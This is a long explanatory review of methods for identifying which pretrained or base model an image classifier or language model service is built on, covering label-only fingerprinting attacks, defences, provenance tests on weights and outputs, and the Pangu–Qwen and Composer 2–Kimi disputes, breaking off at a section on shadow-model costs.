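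The attacker sends both pictures to the victim and compares the labels. The photograph's label alone would be useless, because nobody outside the company knows whether a dog-and-cat classifier will call an aeroplane a dog or a cat. If the victim contains $F_i$, it reduces both pictures to nearly the same features, so the company's classifier should give them the same label. If the victim contains a different extractor, the two pictures usually produce different features, and the labels match only by chance.

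The matching proportion $P_i$ is the share of candidate $i$'s pairs for which the two labels agree. The attack names the candidate with the highest proportion, unless that proportion is below

$$\tau=\max\!\left(\frac{1.5}{c},\;0.3\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of categories. A classifier that chose among $c$ labels at random would match on about $1/c$ of the pairs, and the first term is one and a half times that. For the dog-and-cat service, the threshold is 0.75. If 47 of 50 ResNet18 pairs match and no other candidate has more than 31 matches, the attack names ResNet18. If the best candidate has only 36 matches, or 0.72, it answers "none". For five or more categories, the threshold is always 0.3. Chen and colleagues chose that number by training five practice students on each candidate, which makes these students shadow models.

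Their main experiment had seven candidates, including two AlexNets with the same architecture from different providers. They built 126 students with frozen extractors, three on each candidate for each of six tasks. The tasks were telling dogs from cats, reading digits, tagging faces with 40 attributes, and sorting each of three collections of everyday objects. The photographs in the pairs came from a public collection unrelated to the students' training data.

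| Pairs per candidate | Queries for seven candidates | Students identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 |
| 2 | 28 | 77 of 126 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 of 126 |

Guessing would identify about 18. With more than ten pairs per candidate, the attack is also competitive with the method of Wang and colleagues, even though Wang's method uses probabilities. But Chen and colleagues made the attack somewhat easier by assuming that the attacker knows how many of the teacher's layers the student reuses and how the service prepares a picture before classifying it.

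Victims with more categories are easier to identify, because accidental matches are rarer. When Chen and colleagues sent pairs made for VGG19 to the three dog-and-cat students built on VGG16, the proportions of pairs that matched were 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86. For the three VGG16 students that sort pictures into 100 categories, the proportions were 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08.

### When the component is not on the list

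Chen and colleagues tested how often the attack correctly returns "none" using 18 students of GoogLeNet, which they had left off the list, and 36 networks that they had trained from scratch. The attack returned "none" for 13 of the GoogLeNet students and 31 of the other networks. For the remaining ten, it returned a model that the victim didn't contain, an error rate of about 19%.

False positives would be a serious problem for anyone searching for misuse. Suppose a model's owner checks 100 services, ten of which contain one of the listed models, and the error rates are the same as in the experiment. The attack would correctly identify all ten, but it would also name a candidate for about 17 of the other 90, so most of the accusations would be false.

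The dog-and-cat results above suggest one source of such errors. Two of the three VGG16 students matched VGG19's pairs often enough to pass the 0.75 threshold, so the attack would have named the wrong model for both if VGG16 had been missing from the list. The error rate was also higher for GoogLeNet's students (28%) than for the networks trained from scratch (14%), perhaps because GoogLeNet learned from the same ImageNet pictures as all seven candidates. With only five errors in each group, though, the difference could be due to chance.

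*Holmes* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the related task of deciding whether a suspect model is a stolen copy of a particular victim model. One established method, dataset inference, easily misclassifies an independently trained model as stolen if its training data is similar to the victim's.

### Matches that carry little evidence

Crafted pictures rarely look like anything the victim was trained to classify, and some victims give the same label to nearly every unfamiliar picture. In the extreme case, a service that answers "cat" to every picture matches on every pair for every candidate, so its matching proportions give no information about which component it uses.

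To deal with this, Chen and colleagues set aside the matches on the most common label and count the rest, which they call the supporting set. If 42 of 50 pairs match, 39 of them on "cat" and three on "dog", the supporting set has three members. They accept the attack's answer only if the supporting set has at least

$$\left\lceil \log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\rceil$$

members, which is seven for $\alpha=0.01$. Otherwise the attacker sends more pairs, up to a fixed limit.

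The formula is based on how a random classifier would behave. Only its most common label can have a probability above one half, because any other label is at most as likely and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Each match on a less common label therefore multiplies the probability of the observed answers by at most one half. After seven such matches, that probability is at most $(1/2)^7$, or about 0.8%.

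In the experiments, every answer that passed this test was right. Of the 126 answers, 32 passed with 10 pairs per candidate, 97 with 20 pairs, and 125 with 50 pairs. The test was especially useful when the attacker had no photographs and built the pairs from random noise. With 100 such pairs per candidate, the plain attack identified only 82 students. The test accepted 41 of the answers, all of them correct.

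But the test only rules out a random classifier, not a different teacher. A GoogLeNet student trained to recognize digits isn't random and can give crafted pictures a variety of labels, so it could pass the test even when the attack identifies the wrong teacher. Chen and colleagues report the test's results only for victims whose teacher was on the list, so its perfect record doesn't show that it would have prevented any of the ten false identifications.

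The 1% figure bounds the probability of one exact sequence of answers, but many sequences contain seven or more supporting matches. A two-category service that tossed a coin for every picture would match on about 50 of 100 pairs, with roughly 20 matches on the less common label. It would easily meet the supporting-set requirement, and only the matching threshold of 0.75 would stop it. The supporting set is better understood as a check that the matches don't nearly all fall on one label than as a guarantee of 99% confidence.

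### Discarded and fine-tuned layers

A company may reuse only the earlier layers of a teacher. Chen and colleagues divided each teacher into blocks of layers and built students without the last block or the last two. They also no longer assumed that the attacker knows where the cut is, so the attacker makes pairs for every possible cut and tries them from the shallowest to the deepest until the answer becomes "none". The attack still identified all 126 students that lacked one block, but only 83 of those that lacked two.

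Different image models detect much the same edges and textures in their early layers. A crafted picture that reproduces a photograph's early features must have the same edges in the same places, so it looks like the photograph, and nearly any model will give both the same label. In the deeper layers, two pictures that look different can have the same features in one model, but such pairs rarely have matching features in other models.

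After fine-tuning, a pair still works as long as the student's features stay close to the teacher's. The attack generally became less accurate as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more blocks. The best candidate's lead over the second shrank most for students of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. All three use batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the numbers that pass through the network. Training on new pictures shifts those averages, and Chen and colleagues suspect this changes the features considerably.

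How far the weights move probably matters more than how many of them the company allows to change. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four or five blocks, they made the training steps 100 times smaller, and they suggest the smaller steps could make a student easier to identify than one with fewer fine-tuned blocks. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They used only the teacher to alter pictures so that a student would put them in a chosen category. This worked 88.0% of the time on a PyTorch student with frozen layers and 87.4% on one whose layers had all undergone brief, gentle fine-tuning.

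### Comparing the candidates with each other

Making pairs as described so far requires the candidate's weights. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Its candidates are encoders, pretrained models that turn an input into features, and some companies sell access to encoders without publishing the weights. The attacker submits slightly altered pictures to the encoder, sees how the features change, and estimates how to adjust the pixels. This takes a million queries to the encoder per candidate, but none of them go to the victim.

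For each candidate, the attacker makes five crafted pictures for each of ten photographs. The candidate's score $\zeta_i$ is the share of these 50 pictures that get the same label from the victim as the original photograph. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, Fu and colleagues ask whether one score stands out from the rest:

$$z_i=\frac{\zeta_i-\bar\zeta}{s},$$

where $\bar\zeta$ is the mean of the $N$ scores and $s$ is their sample standard deviation. The attack names a candidate if it is the only one with $z_i>1.7$, and answers "none" otherwise. Fu and colleagues chose 1.7 because a normally distributed quantity exceeds it about 4.45% of the time.

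The researchers combined six encoders with three tasks (everyday objects, house numbers and 101 kinds of food) to build 18 services, all with frozen encoders. The attack identified the encoder in 16 services and returned "none" for the other two, which both read house numbers. In one of these, the true encoder had the lowest score of the six. When the researchers retrained the classifiers with different random starting weights, the attack still never identified a wrong encoder.

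The method also works on a victim that outputs sentences. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a public model that answers questions about images, contains one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Because the model returns no category labels, Fu and colleagues prompted it to rate how similar each crafted picture was to the original photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true encoder scored 0.73 and six other candidates scored between 0.57 and 0.66. This gave the true encoder a $z$ of 1.88, enough to identify it. When the researchers removed the true encoder from the list, the highest $z$ was 1.52, and the attack correctly returned "none". The result is promising but comes from a single victim.

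### How far one score can stand out

The value of $z$ depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose $N-1$ candidates have the same score $a$ and one has the higher score $a+d$. The mean is $a+d/N$, so the highest score is $d(N-1)/N$ above it. The sample variance is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{N-1}\left[(N-1)\left(\frac{d}{N}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d(N-1)}{N}\right)^2\right]=\frac{d^2}{N},$$

and therefore

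$$z=\frac{d(N-1)/N}{d/\sqrt N}=\frac{N-1}{\sqrt N}.$$

No set of $N$ scores can produce a higher value. The maximum is 2.27 for seven candidates, 2.04 for six, 1.79 for five and 1.50 for four. With four candidates or fewer, the value cannot reach 1.7, so the attack returns "none" even if every pair for the true encoder matches and no other pair does.

The formula also no longer contains the difference $d$, so a tiny lead gives the same $z$ as a huge one if the other scores are equal to each other. The true encoder matched on 18 of 50 pictures for the object service built on MobileNetV3, but on only one of 50 for the food service built on CLIP. The other candidates matched on none in either test, and the true encoder's $z$ was 2.04 in both. The attack counts both as clear identifications. Yet if unrelated pictures matched at a chance rate of 1 in 101, a candidate would have at least one match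 in 50 about 39% of the time.

The same weakness can produce false identifications. Fu and colleagues repeated the test on the six object services with the true encoder removed from the candidate list. They claim in their introduction that the attack never identifies a wrong encoder, even in this situation, but their results include one such error. For the service built on Hugging Face's ResNet-34, one of the five remaining candidates had a single match and the other four had none. The single match gave a $z$ of 1.79, and the attack identified that candidate as the encoder.

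With their published scores, one can repeat the exercise for the other 12 services and compare their rule with Chen and colleagues' fixed threshold of 0.3 for all three tasks.

| Rule for naming a candidate | Correct, true encoder on the list | Wrong encoder named, true encoder removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only one $z$ above 1.7 | 16 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Highest score at least 0.3 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
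| Both conditions | 10 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The two rules fail on different services. Comparing candidates fails when nearly all scores are zero and one or a few are raised by accidental matches. The fixed threshold fails when the victim tends to match every candidate. On one object service, even the wrong candidates scored between 0.36 and 0.42. Requiring both conditions prevents all four errors but loses six of the 16 identifications. Chen and colleagues tuned the 0.3 threshold for pairs made with full knowledge of the weights, so a lower one might suit these rougher pictures better. However, 18 services are too few to choose a new value.

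### Identification by timing

In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) used both the victim's answers and its response times to identify its pretrained model. They fine-tuned all layers of 27 public image models on CIFAR-10, making 15 versions of each, ten for practice and five as victims. The attacker first times ten answers from the victim and keeps the candidates whose practice versions take about as long. This shortlist included the right model for 98.5% of the victims.

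The attacker then sends five pictures, altered so that image models misclassify them. Models make different mistakes on these pictures, and the attacker has chosen the five on which the shortlisted models disagree most. For each picture, the attacker compares the victim's five highest probabilities with the average for each candidate's practice versions and picks the closest candidate. A majority vote over the five pictures gives the answer. The attack was right for 88.8% of victims on average, compared with 3.7% for guessing among 27 models, and the whole process took fewer than 20 queries.

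It's impressive that this works after every layer has changed, because fingerprinting pairs are least reliable then. But the attacker has to know the victim's task, have similar pictures, see probabilities and train 270 shadow models. The timings also came from the researchers' own server, and varying traffic and hardware would make them noisier on a commercial service.

The experiment shows less about identifying a pretrained component than the accuracy suggests. Each of the 27 candidates had a different architecture, so an attack that recognised only the architecture would have scored just as well. Every victim model also started from one of the candidates, so the experiment didn't test whether the attack could tell when a victim used none of them.

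### Larger encoders and unknown preprocessing

Most of the candidates in these experiments are convolutional networks from the 2010s. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that companies may now start from much larger models such as CLIP or ViT, which uses the transformer design common in language models. It also says that many real services return only the top label, which supports Chen and colleagues' choice not to use probabilities.

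The evidence for identifying these larger models from labels is weaker. CLIP was the only such model among the six encoders in Fu and colleagues' classification tests. When it was the true encoder, its pictures matched 50% of the time on everyday objects, 16% on house numbers and 2% on food. These figures probably understate what is possible, because CLIP's weights are public and an attacker could use them directly to make better pairs.

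A service may also resize or pad a picture before its encoder receives it, which can spoil carefully chosen pixels. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered some of these hidden steps from commercial models that accept images, including versions of GPT and Claude. Such models usually cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit. Hu and colleagues showed them a six-by-six grid of coloured squares and asked for the grid's size. If a coloured square's width is a multiple of the patch width, the borders between squares fall exactly between patches. Each patch then has a single colour, so the borders are hard to detect and the model often miscounts.

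The attacker varies the width of the squares and looks for regularly spaced drops in accuracy. If the service keeps the image at its original scale, the spacing between drops equals the patch width $P$. If it shrinks or enlarges every image from $L$ to $S$ pixels across, the spacing is

$$T=\frac{PL}{S}.$$

For example, if the drops come every 28 pixels on an image 672 pixels wide, then $S/P=672/28=24$. This fits 14-pixel patches in a 336-pixel image or 16-pixel patches in a 384-pixel image. To decide between them, the attacker resizes test images to each size before sending them and checks which version more often gets the same answer as the original. Resizing to the correct size should change the answers less, because the service then doesn't resize the images again.

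Patch width and image size are attributes that different encoders can share, so they don't identify an encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, both on the list in the LLaVA test, have the same values but different weights. Knowing the values would still help an identification attack, since the attacker could rule out candidates that don't fit and prepare the crafted pictures at the right size. Hu and colleagues instead used the information to make altered images that mislead one chosen model and leave others unaffected.

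### Defences against identification

Chen and colleagues tested two defences on 21 students that classify everyday objects, three for each teacher.

| Defence | Students identified | Average accuracy of the students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 21 | 77.5% |
| Random cropping and resizing | 13 of 21 | 72.3% |
| Retrained features | 7 of 21 | 79.1% |

The first defence randomly crops each incoming picture to 85% of its area and stretches it back to full size. The service usually still classifies an ordinary photograph correctly, but a crafted picture depends on exact pixel values, which this changes. A company can add the step to a finished service without retraining anything. However, it lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, and the attack still identifies most of the students.

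The second defence comes from Wang and colleagues. The company retrains all of the student's layers to classify well while moving its features away from the teacher's. Chen and colleagues did this by minimising

$$\text{classification loss}-\lambda\cdot\text{distance from the teacher's features}.$$

The attack still identified seven students, more than the three expected from guessing but too few for any single answer to be reliable. The students' accuracy rose slightly, probably because the retraining also fine-tuned the whole network for its task. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 91.0% for a model that recognises irises, but fell from 98.6% to 95.7% for one that recognises faces. The defence also hid both models from their zero-feature method, but training the face model took about two hours instead of several minutes.

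Chen and colleagues tried to get around the defences by making pairs from shallower layers, where the student might have changed less. The attack then performed worse, identifying 10 or 11 students protected by cropping and five protected by retraining. They did not try a more demanding attack that would match features at several depths at once, leaving it for later work. The table therefore shows how the defences perform against attackers who have done little to adapt.

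Retraining works equally well for a company protecting a trade secret and for one hiding its use of a model whose licence forbids that use. So a model's owner who gets the answer "none" can't conclude that a service was built without the model.

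## Identifying the base model of a language model

Pretraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and fine-tuning a public one costs far less, so companies have a strong incentive to build on someone else's model. Identifying that model is harder than it was for the dog-and-cat service, because a fingerprinting pair is made through thousands of tiny adjustments to pixels, and text can't be changed that finely. Attackers can still search for unusual prompts by swapping whole tokens. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) mentions one such method, TRAP, which constructs the prompts using a candidate model's parameters.

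Many applications also add a system prompt to the attacker's prompt. These hidden instructions, such as "You are a polite assistant for bank customers", change the model's answers. Most models choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get two different replies. An outsider doesn't know the system prompt, the sampling settings or any extra steps, such as looking up documents and adding them to the question. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) calls these together the prompting configuration.

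Researchers use "fingerprinting" for three tasks. A customer may want to know which released model is answering, down to the version. The owner of a public model may want to know whether a company fine-tuned it to make a product. Anyone with two downloaded weight files may want to know whether they share an origin. OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, for example, share a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Telling them apart requires traits that fine-tuning changes, while tracing them to Qwen2.5-7B requires traits that survive it.

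### Which released model is answering

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. When Pasquini and colleagues tried this, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", openchat_3.5 answered "ChatGPT", and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind.

Their own method, LLMmap, sends the application a few fixed questions and passes the replies to a classifier trained on the replies of known models. A good question $q$ gets different replies from different versions $v$ and $v'$, but similar replies from one version under different configurations $s$ and $s'$. If $d$ measures the distance between two replies, then

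$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(M_v(q),M_{v'}(q))\big]\ \text{should be large and}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(M_v(q)),s'(M_v(q)))\big]\ \text{small},$$

where $M_v(q)$ is the reply of version $v$. Questions about the model itself often work well. "What's the size of your training set?" usually gets an invented answer, but different versions tend to invent different ones. Some questions that reveal little alone still improve the result, because they separate particular versions that the other questions confuse.

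With eight questions, LLMmap identified which of 42 model versions an application used with over 95% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for guessing. It could distinguish two releases of Phi-3-medium that differ only in how much text they can process at once. LLMmap needs far fewer queries than Chen and colleagues' image attack, partly because it receives text instead of labels and partly because its classifier has already been trained on each candidate's answers. Pasquini and colleagues ran all the test applications themselves, so accuracy on real products could be lower. A second version of the classifier can handle models outside the original 42 by turning the replies into a signature that an attacker can compare with a growing database.

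LLMmap is much worse at finding a parent model. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to rank the possible parents of 22 suspect models, the true parent came first for only five and in the top three for 11. LLMmap looks for differences between versions, including those that fine-tuning creates, so this result is little evidence against its original use.

Newer methods for recognising a released model need much shorter replies. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses one-word answers, and *One Sequence Is Enough* uses sequences of whole numbers. Model equality testing is another option for a customer who only wants to check that a service runs the model it advertises. It sends the same requests to the service and a reference copy of that model, then compares the distributions of replies.

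### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its parent

*Matching Pairs* (2023), an early study of base model identification, used ten base models, including BLOOM, OPT and GPT-2, and one fine-tuned version of each. The researchers trained a separate attribution model for each base model. With ten fine-tuned models, one error changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. Every fine-tuned model came from one of the ten base models, so the study included no cases where the correct answer was "none".

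Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested a method on over 600 models that requires no training. The tester sends $T$ short random prompts to the suspect $g$ and the candidate parent $f$ and compares only the first token of each reply. The share of prompts on which the tokens agree is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big).$$

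The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model continues the same way. If the suspect model samples its tokens, the tester repeats each prompt and takes the most frequent token.

Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so no fixed level of agreement shows that one model was derived from another. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect model agrees with several controls, which are public models it was not derived from. The candidate counts as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

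### A test with three controls

Suppose a suspect agrees with a candidate on 210 of 500 prompts, or 42%, and with three controls on 34%, 30% and 25%. The usual z-test for two proportions divides the candidate's lead over a control by the typical size of chance differences:

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{\mu+\mu_i}{2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the suspect's agreement with control $i$. For the closest control, this gives $z=0.08/0.0307=2.61$. The corresponding p-value is 0.0046, which is the probability of a lead at least this large if the true rates of agreement were equal.

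Each extra comparison could produce a significant result by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues use stricter thresholds when there are more controls. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with 0.05 divided by 3, then by 2, then by 1, and every p-value has to meet its threshold.

| Control's agreement with the suspect | Threshold | p-value with 500 prompts | p-value with 100 prompts |
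|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.017 | 0.000000006 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.025 | 0.00004 | 0.039 |
| 34% | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

With 500 prompts, all three pass and the test identifies the candidate as the parent. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, the second p-value is too high, so the test identifies no parent.

Using more prompts can cause the opposite error. If the suspect agrees with the candidate on 42% of 10,000 prompts and with the control on 40%, the p-value is about 0.002. This is good evidence that the suspect agrees more often with the candidate, but similar training data could produce a two-point lead even if neither model descends from the other. The 5% error limit doesn't account for this resemblance because it covers only chance variation in which prompts were sampled.

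The experiments used two benchmarks, one with ten base models and the other with 57 smaller, more varied ones. Every base model served as both a candidate and a control. Precision is the share of parents named by the test that are correct, and recall is the share of fine-tuned models whose parent the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion parameters | Recall |
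|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of larger models and below 10% on the other. If all the controls are general-purpose models, a tester can mistake the ordinary similarity between two programming models for evidence that one descends from the other.

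Nikolić and colleagues also cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 without lowering accuracy. From every 64 random prompts, they kept the one on which the candidates and controls gave the most varied answers. Two base models that agreed on 64% of random prompts agreed on only 16% of the selected ones. However, the selected prompts are not a random sample, so the formal error limit no longer applies.

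Heavy fine-tuning can hide the parent completely. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent had the highest agreement for 93% of the fine-tuned models in one benchmark and 89% in the other. Sending more prompts wouldn't help much with the rest, because they resemble another model more than their true parent. Nikolić and colleagues argue that changing a model this much would usually cost nearly as much as pretraining. They did not test cases where builders deliberately disguise a model's origin.

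A suspect can also have more than one ancestor. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore returns a set of models instead of just one. Its method looks for a model that is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, adds it to the set, and repeats the test on the remaining models until it finds no more. The set is meant to contain every true relative with a chosen probability. *Stemma* (2026) tests one candidate at a time. It uses the candidate's token scores to construct the test but needs only text from the suspect.

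### Evidence that only the owner has

A model's owner may know things about its training that outsiders don't. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a dispute over whether Llama3-V came from MiniCPM. Testers asked about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked the answers for the corresponding modern characters. Knowledge this rare is much stronger evidence than similar answers to ordinary questions, but few models have such an unusual specialty.

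Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data to identify a base model, which is possible if the model's owner recorded that order. Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and developers usually shuffle the examples. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same texts, but how well it memorized each one does not depend on the owner's random order.

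The owner takes $n$ training examples $x_i$, notes the position $t_i$ of each in the training run, and finds the probability $p(x_i)$ that the suspect gives to it. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation

$$\rho\big(\{\log p(x_i)\},\{t_i\}\big),$$

which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Even for a model tested on its own training data, the correlation was typically only 0.001 to 0.1. But its significance grows with the number of examples:

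$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}\approx\rho\sqrt n .$$

A correlation of 0.01 gives $t\approx1$ with 10,000 examples, which could easily be chance. With a million examples, it gives $t\approx10$ and a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. The owner can reduce the number of queries about tenfold by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of an unrelated model, because some texts are easier for any model to predict.

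Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training data. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of them. The three highest p-values, all above $10^{-5}$, came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also works after much longer training, but it needs more queries. The researchers tested the order of one portion of an OLMo model's training data, after which the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. They still got a p-value below $10^{-4}$, using 256 million tokens of queries. They also found that a widely used Pythia model was apparently mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on data without duplicates, but it matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

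Outsiders usually can't run this test, because few developers publish their training data in order. The test also requires the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many services don't return. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the owner can estimate this probability from ordinary replies, and that even one reply per estimate gave low p-values.

An owner who sees only text, such as a suspicious account's posts, has less evidence. One method counts phrases in the text that also appear in the owner's training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model gives the suspect text an unusually high probability. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but most of the tests used models with only 3 million parameters. It stopped working once the suspect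 model's builders had fine-tuned it on 1% as many documents as were used in pretraining.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Anyone who has both models' weights can avoid the problems of sampling and hidden prompts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are independent, meaning that they began from separate random weights. By this definition, a distilled model is independent of its source, because it may share the source's behaviour but not its starting weights.

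The test relies on the arbitrary order of the neurons in a hidden layer. Random starting weights influence which neuron takes on which role, and fine-tuning usually leaves the neurons in those roles. Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron of one model with a neuron of the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. Each neuron in a fine-tuned copy tends to pair with the one in the same position, whereas the pairing for an unrelated model is a random shuffle. A shuffle of only five neurons would reproduce the original order by chance once in 120 times on average, and this is far less likely in real layers, which have thousands of neurons.

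Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. In a separate test, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2-70B.

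Two models trained on the same data, but from different random weights and in a different data order, served as a check for false alarms. The test found no connection between them. Comparing outputs was less reliable, because CodeLlama, a fine-tuned Llama 2, gave token probabilities further from Llama 2's than two independently trained models did. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant, which is a serious objection to any test based only on similar answers.

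Someone can hide a copied model from the first test by shuffling its neurons, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for layers in which every neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It matches the neurons of one model to those of the other twice, once using the outputs of each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the neurons changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. The test's p-values aren't guaranteed to be exact, but for 141 pairs of unrelated models they looked like p-values produced by chance. The test still detected the connection when the researchers replaced each of 32 main processing layers, one at a time, with a layer trained from scratch. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

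Zhang and Goldstein's method can start with one matrix from each model, the table of numbers that represents its tokens. It finds the rotation that best aligns the two tables and calculates how likely such a close match would be by chance. If the models use different vocabularies, the method compares only the tokens they share. It made no errors on the LeaFBench benchmark. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also finds that training preserves a fingerprint of a model's random starting weights and that different random seeds leave different fingerprints.

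### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. A few days later, the group HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the group argued that Huawei had expanded the smaller model into a mixture of experts and continued training it, a technique called upcycling.

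Yoon and colleagues compared the two models' public weight files. Each layer has four attention matrices, which help the model combine information from different tokens. For each kind of matrix, they calculated how widely the weights were spread in every layer and plotted the results as a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's four curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found strong similarities in a known case of upcycling, where Alibaba had made a mixture-of-experts model from its own Qwen-1.8B.

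Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, where it first appeared.

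zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers also found copyright notices from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used and had marked that code. The notices show that Huawei reused code, which it doesn't deny, but they aren't evidence that it reused weights.

The correlation is suggestive but not conclusive. Each curve has only one value per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so two curves can correlate strongly just because both rise and fall at similar depths. In later evaluations, Zhang and Goldstein measured 99.6% accuracy for the method on LeaFBench, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gave high scores even to models of independent origin. Huawei's reported denial doesn't explain the correlation. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, but applying the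 neuron-matching or rotation tests to the two weight files, or examining early checkpoints from Huawei's training run, could provide better evidence.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. A developer using the name Fynn identified the base model within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed the software's traffic through a local program and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request. The identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, a public model from Moonshot, and to reinforcement learning.

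An identifier can be wrong, as can a model's answer about its own name, but Cursor confirmed this one. Vice president Lee Robinson acknowledged the connection within hours. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

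In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor rather than accusing it of theft, and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting provider Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had originally met the licence's attribution requirements.

A leaked name and an admission identified Composer 2's base model, and neither depended on a fingerprinting test. This kind of evidence is easy to lose. Cursor's previous model had blocked the kind of interception that revealed the name, and the company quickly fixed the leak in Composer 2.

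Composer 2 would have been difficult to trace to Kimi with a statistical test. Outsiders don't have Composer 2's weights, so they can't match its neurons with Kimi's. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the total computing came from the base, which means that Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same Kimi base, Cursor's share was 85%, or nearly six times as much as the base, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. By comparison, when Zhu and colleagues traced Llemma to Llama 2, they had both sets of weights, and Llemma's additional training used little more than a third as many tokens as Llama 2's.

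## What shadow models cost for each goal

Besides querying the victim model, an attacker may have to train shadow models for practice, pay to query a candidate model, or run long computations. Chen and colleagues criticized earlier attacks for needing shadow models or a massive number of queries, and presented identification as less demanding. Whether they were right depends on which earlier attack one compares it with and which resources one counts.

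### Where shadow models come from

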